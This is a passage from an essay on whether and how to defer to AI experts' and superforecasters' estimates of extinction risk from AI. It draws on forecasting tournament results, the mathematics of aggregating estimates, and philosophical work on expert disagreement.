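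The experts did better on AI. Four of the questions concerned AI progress: three about scores on standard tests and one about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a 9.7% chance and experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad result, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. An earlier experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt had a similar result. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine-learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress on AI tests between 2021 and 2023, but the researchers improved in the second year while the superforecasters continued to guess too low.

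There are two problems with treating this as a reason to side with the AI experts. The first is that the tournament's experts also expected more progress in climate technology than superforecasters did, and there it made them less accurate. For 2024, experts predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps specialists in a technology tend to expect it to advance quickly, which happened to be right for AI.

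The other problem is that the superforecasters' mistakes about the speed of AI don't explain most of the gap between their extinction estimates and the experts'. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070. According to Hadshar, this raised the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. Superforecasters who accepted that they had expected AI to progress too slowly would probably raise their estimates, but those estimates would still be well below the experts'.

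Accuracy on the 38 questions also had almost no correlation with participants' views on long-term risk, so a layperson can't use these scores to choose between 0.38% and 3%. More of the questions will have answers in 2030.

Reciprocal scores seem to favour the sceptics, because the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk of extinction. The median was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. Karger and colleagues also found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how worried other participants were. But nobody knows whether people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also more accurate about the distant future. Superforecasters' higher scores came from predicting one another, and Hadshar points out that they are a small social group who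 often discuss forecasts together.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The institute started a more recent test, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in 2025. Its 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations make forecasts every month, and superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematics problems of which only one had been solved at the time. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI model Claude to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis (*An Anthropic mathematician just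 solved math's most famous problem*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software for checking proofs, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so a single surprise doesn't show that the panel was badly calibrated. It does fit the pattern of the Olympiad and the earlier tests, in which forecasters also expected too little of AI. It doesn't help anyone choose between the groups, though, because superforecasters and the public had given similar estimates to the experts. Metaculus forecasters answered a related question, about whether AI would solve the next problem rather than how soon. Around November 2025, they gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium Prize problem to fall, in answer to isinlor (2020), in *Will the next Millennium Prize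 Problem be solved by AI?*

### The expert panel in 2026

Superforecasters no longer expect slower AI progress than experts do. In the 2022 tournament, they gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI existed, while experts gave 9%. On a different question about AGI in April and May 2026, superforecasters' median date was 2047 and experts' was 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also reports that superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's effect on society about twice as much as experts had over the previous nine months.

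On some kinds of harm, superforecasters are now slightly more worried than experts. In the panel's next round, in May and June 2026, superforecasters gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The experts' median was 62% and the public's was 35%.

An event that kills 50 people is very different from one that kills a tenth of humanity. For the larger event, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The report gives no medians for the superforecasters on this question, so it doesn't settle whether the 2022 gap between the two groups has closed.

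These figures don't show that AI experts have become less worried since 2022, when their estimate was 12%. Both estimates concern a catastrophe of the same size, but tournament participants gave one overall probability, while the panel gave a probability for each scenario. To get an overall figure, we would need to know how likely each expert thinks the scenarios are. For example, someone who accepted both medians and gave rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress 75% would arrive at 4%. The 12% also came from a different group, about 30 AI specialists who had debated for months, whereas the panel includes economists and policy researchers as well.

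## Whether disagreement defeats deference

AI experts disagree widely about catastrophe, so the argument against deferring to them depends on its first two premises. The first half of premise 2 is that wide disagreement shows the experts are unreliable. Simple algebra shows how far that is true.

### What a wide spread proves

Suppose three experts put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 5% and 30%, and the correct value is 10%. (For an event that can happen only once, "correct" has to mean something like the probability an ideal reasoner would reach from today's evidence.) The experts miss by 9, 5 and 20 percentage points, so their squared errors are 81, 25 and 400, which average 168.7. The mean of the three estimates is 12%, which misses by only 2 points, so its squared error is 4. The difference between 168.7 and 4 is the variance of the estimates, which is their average squared distance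 from their mean.

The same relationship holds for any set of estimates x with mean m, and any correct value t:

(m − t)² = average of (x − t)² − average of (x − m)²

The squared error of a group's average estimate equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the estimates. Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, calls this the diversity prediction theorem. A squared error can't be negative, so the average individual squared error can't be smaller than the variance. Whatever the truth is, experts who say 1%, 5% and 30% have a typical error of at least about 13 percentage points (the square root of the variance, 164.7). But the spread sets no minimum for the group's error. If the correct value were 12%, their mean would be exactly right.

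Katja Grace draws the same distinction in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She writes that her respondents' predictions vary so much that individual predictions must be fairly inaccurate on average, but that this does not show whether the respondents' aggregate judgement is good.

So we can't infer from individuals' unreliability whether the group is reliable. Three experts who said 28%, 30% and 32% would have a variance of only 2.7, but their mean would still miss by 20 points. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) describes an experiment in which the group's mean was worse than about 85% of the individual estimates.

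More spread does not make a group more accurate either. If the third expert said 60% instead of 30%, the variance would rise from 164.7 to 724.7 and the group's squared error from 4 to 144, because the new estimate is much worse. Romaniega (2023) criticises arguments for diversity that overlook this. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) reports no meaningful correlation between the spread of estimates and the group's error.

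The greatest danger to a group is a bias that its members share. Page gives a formula for the expected squared error of the mean of n estimates:

B² + Var/n + Cov × (n − 1)/n

Var is how much each person's estimate varies at random, Cov is how much those variations move together, and B is the average bias. With 2,778 respondents, the Var term almost vanishes, but B² stays the same however many people answer. If AI researchers as a profession are too alarmed or too complacent, surveying more of them won't reduce that bias.

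The best evidence that experts' errors partly cancel comes from the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, on the 38 questions with known answers, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. It also found weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, though the median didn't beat a forecast that extended the trend.

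This may not carry over to extinction. Even on the short-range questions, superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI and overestimated climate technology, so averaging the two groups could not have corrected the error. Forecasters can discover such biases once the outcomes are known, but *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as having slow feedback and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". A shared bias about extinction could therefore go unnoticed for decades.

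### Which average to use

Even a reader who trusts the group has to choose how to combine its estimates. Suppose five experts say 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The median is 5% and the mean is 17.2%. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, gives 4.4%. It converts each probability to odds (20% becomes 0.25, or one to four), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability.

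The methods suit different ideas about why the experts disagree. The mean suits a reader who thinks one of the five is right but has no idea which, because each estimate then has a one-in-five chance of being correct. The geometric mean makes more sense if every expert is making a noisy estimate of the same quantity and tends to be wrong by some factor, such as ten times too high or too low. In comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay that used geometric means, its author defended the geometric mean of odds as a default but accepted that there was a reasonable case for simple means.

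The geometric mean is also very sensitive to tiny estimates. If the most sceptical of the five experts said one in a million instead of 0.1%, the geometric mean would fall from 4.4% to 1.1%, while the median and the mean would hardly change. A single estimate of zero would make it zero. A quarter of the respondents to the 2022 AI Impacts survey put the probability of the worst outcome at zero, so this method would put the whole profession's estimate at zero too.

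How estimates are combined matters much less for economic forecasts. In *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds*, the median missed by 19% on average and the mean by 20%. Experts' estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe differ by factors of a hundred or more, so their combined estimate can be 4% or 17% depending on the method used.

### When agreement adds evidence

Both camps tend to cite the number of experts on their side. Goldman argues that additional experts who agree add no evidence unless they are at least partly independent of those already counted. His argument uses Bayes' rule, which measures the strength of evidence by how much more likely that evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false.

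Suppose expert X has an 80% chance of believing a claim if it is true and a 40% chance if it is false. X's belief is then twice as likely if the claim is true, so a reader who began at 50% should move to 67%. If a second expert, Y, is just as good and reaches the same view independently, the odds that the claim is true double again and the reader should move to 80%. But if Y believes whatever X believes, Y would have agreed whether or not the claim was true, and the reader should stay at 67%. Someone who copies X only 80% of the time also adds nothing if they are just as likely to copy X when X is wrong as when X is right. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

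When expert Y agrees with expert X, the agreement is further evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. Y could meet this condition by running a separate experiment or by checking X's reasons for flaws. On this view, the long list of names under the *Statement on AI Risk* is strong evidence only if many of the signatories would have refused to sign had Hinton and Bengio been mistaken. The same applies to sceptics who take their view from LeCun.

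Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle isn't true in general, that its formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption, and that the examples meant to support it are unconvincing. A novice usually doesn't know how reliable an expert is. If a follower is good at recognising reliable people, the fact that they follow the expert is a reason to trust the expert, even if they now accept everything the expert says. A machine-learning researcher who defers to Hinton about extinction, for example, has probably read his technical work, which most laypeople can't judge.

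Goldman could answer that this follower does discriminate, since someone who picks good leaders will more often agree with a leader who is right. He and Coady would then differ mainly over how well followers choose their leaders. Coady also accepts that there is some truth in Goldman's worry, and he illustrates it with information cascades, an idea from economics. In a cascade, people announce their opinions one after another, and later speakers ignore their own evidence because so many others have already agreed. A listener therefore learns very little from the hundredth opinion. Coady still gives a qualified defence of giving weight to the number of experts who hold a view.

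In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett instead weighs experts' agreement by whether a listener should have expected it. If their agreement was certain in advance, they count as one expert. By this test, agreement among AI safety researchers that AI is dangerous adds less than the same agreement among an equal number of people from different fields. Agreement between people who usually disagree is worth more. AI researchers who differ greatly about the size of the risk still mostly want more safety research, and that agreement deserves more weight than a headcount within either camp.

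### Choosing between experts or weighing them all

The second half of premise 2 is that a layperson cannot tell which experts are reliable. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that this is true of most lasting disputes. He thinks that applying any of Goldman's tests requires the expertise the test was supposed to replace. To judge whether scientists are independent enough, for example, a novice must know how much scientists in that field ought to rely on one another, which differs even between branches of one discipline. Experts are usually unreliable when they judge fields outside their own, and a novice who judges between experts is in a worse position than those experts.

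Levy thinks laypeople use these tests to extend trust they already have, for example from a university to a scientist who works there. People who begin by trusting the wrong institutions will apply the same tests just as carefully and end up trusting the wrong experts.

This fits the AI case rather well. Arguments, credentials, interests and track records didn't settle whether the tournament's superforecasters or its AI experts were closer to the truth about extinction. Levy's advice to "trust well" is also harder to follow here than on climate change, his main example, where most scientific institutions are on one side. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared a Turing Award but disagree about the risk from AI, so trusting the award doesn't settle which of them to believe.

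But being unable to tell which expert is right is a reason to ignore them all only if deferring means picking one. Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, argues that it doesn't. She distinguishes between treating experts as authorities and treating them as advisers. An authority's word replaces the listener's own reasons, much as a red light settles whether to stop. An adviser's word is one more piece of evidence to weigh, as when jurors hear experts from the prosecution and the defence. The first resembles full deference and the second partial deference. Advisers who disagree give the listener more evidence, but authorities who disagree leave the listener with no way to proceed, because treating them as authorities rules out weighing one against the other.

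The main argument for treating experts as authorities is that mixing in one's own worse judgement can only add mistakes. Its defenders cite experiments in which subjects predict the colour of a light that flashes green 75% of the time. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People try to match the pattern, so they choose green about 75% of the time and are right only 62.5% of the time. Lackey replies that a listener could do better by following the expert except when the expert is obviously wrong, and that noticing an obvious error requires the listener's own evidence.

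Lackey argues that a novice with no evidence about the subject can still have evidence about the expert, and so has something to weigh. She adds that a novice can tell who explains the issues clearly and listens to questions. This second point helps less with AI risk, because a clear and patient explainer can be badly wrong about the probability of extinction. Levy also warns that well-prepared debaters can outshine real experts. Lackey's distinction still seriously weakens premise 1. Deferring completely requires a very reliable expert, but giving an opinion some weight only requires that it carry some information.

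### Whether the numbers carry any information

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that experts' estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI deserve deference. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three possible grounds for such an estimate. Insurers can calculate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but no past event is similar enough to human extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of small impacts, but there is no comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, and they argue that forecasters' hunches about this risk are no more credible than anyone else's.

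A good track record wouldn't help either, they argue, because ordinary scoring can hardly detect when a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Yet it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better with a standard logarithmic score, and around a trillion with the Brier score, which uses squared errors.

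Hickman (2024), in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, replies that the critics make estimates too. They call for policies that help even if the risk is "negligible", and claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger, which raises the question of how much. Hickman also thinks numbers show when opinions change. For example, in the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, commentators contradicted one another, while the forecast on Metaculus rose from 34% to 45% and then 70%.

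That example concerns an event that was weeks away and similar to earlier wars, so it doesn't answer the objection about extinction. Hickman's other main example accidentally supports the critics, because it shows that small probabilities are hard to handle even for people who work with forecasts. It describes someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the first estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. But 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, so this person's original estimate should have been at least ten times higher.

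Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest on their subject, public policy. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and "experts guessed 5%" is a weak one. A private reader deciding what to believe has no such duty. The essay also gives several reasons why forecasters might exaggerate the risk but omits reasons why they might understate it, because it places the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. One commenter replied that when nobody knows the risk, policies should also work well if it turns out to be high.

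Grace defends using such rough forecasts. She argues that every policy already relies on a guess about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated one. She thinks even rough forecasts can undermine confidence that AI is safe.

A small calculation supports her. If a reader puts the risk at 0.01% but allows a 10% chance that the survey's median of 5% is about right, their overall estimate should be about 0.5%, fifty times higher. To stay near zero, they would have to be almost certain that the median researcher is wrong. The same reasoning counts against extreme pessimism, though less dramatically. A reader who puts the risk at 99% and gives the median the same 10% chance should come down to about 90%. This does not show that the risk is 5%, and a reader fully persuaded by Narayanan and Kapoor would give the survey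 far less than a 10% chance of being right.

### Whether a split field is a dangerous one

Yudkowsky and Soares see the disagreement among experts as a sign that the field is immature, which alarms them because AI companies are building powerful systems they don't understand. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they ask readers to imagine physicists who could grow ever larger bombs while still arguing about why the bombs exploded.

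Disagreement among AI experts plausibly suggests that their field is immature, but the inference isn't secure, because much of the dispute is about things other than how AI systems work. The sceptical and concerned groups in the 2023 adversarial collaboration disagreed about how fast the world changes and how far to trust long theoretical arguments. People could still disagree about both even if they understood every part of an AI system.

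Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the split among experts doesn't prove their thesis, but say it fits their picture of an early, "alchemy-like" field better than a mature one. The step from immaturity to danger depends almost entirely on the claim that companies are building powerful systems they don't understand. If that claim is true, it is worrying whether or not experts agree, so their disagreement adds little to the case for danger. We would also expect experts to be split whether the true risk were 2% or 50%.

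The weaker conclusion that nobody should find the split reassuring does hold. But the field's immaturity is a problem for confident pessimists too. If the field is at the stage of alchemy, it is hard to see how anyone could be nearly certain that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Pessimists could reply that people who don't understand a powerful machine are unlikely to make it safe by luck. That may be a good argument, but readers would have to judge it on its merits, as the two authors recommend.

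### What to use instead

Distrusting experts improves a reader's beliefs only if the reader has something better to rely on. The reader's own hunch is unlikely to be better, since the public did far worse than the tournament's participants. Simple formulas did at least as well as individual participants, but they are little help in forecasting human extinction. There is no trend in extinctions to extend, and the rule that nothing will change gives extinction a probability of zero every year. That rule has been right so far, but it would have the same record if humanity had survived by luck.

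This comparison is the best reply to premise 1, which requires experts to meet some fixed standard. But giving experts weight could make a reader's estimate worse if they share a bias that laypeople don't. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a bias is likely, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. No scores exist for extinction itself that could show whether they are right.

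Sometimes it doesn't matter which experts are right. Suppose a safeguard would halve the risk of a catastrophe, and society values avoiding that catastrophe at 2,000 times the safeguard's cost. The safeguard is worth buying if the risk is above 0.1%, the point at which its expected benefit equals its cost. The tournament's median estimates for extinction by 2100 were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Both are above 0.1%, so a reader can support the safeguard without choosing between the groups. Individual forecasters with much lower estimates could still object, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the lowest quarter of superforecasters gave estimates too close to zero to see on the graph.

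If the safeguard cost ten times as much, the threshold would be 1%. Buying it would then be justified on the AI experts' median but not on the superforecasters'. A reader who took a weighted average of the two medians would buy it only if they gave the AI experts at least 24% of the weight.
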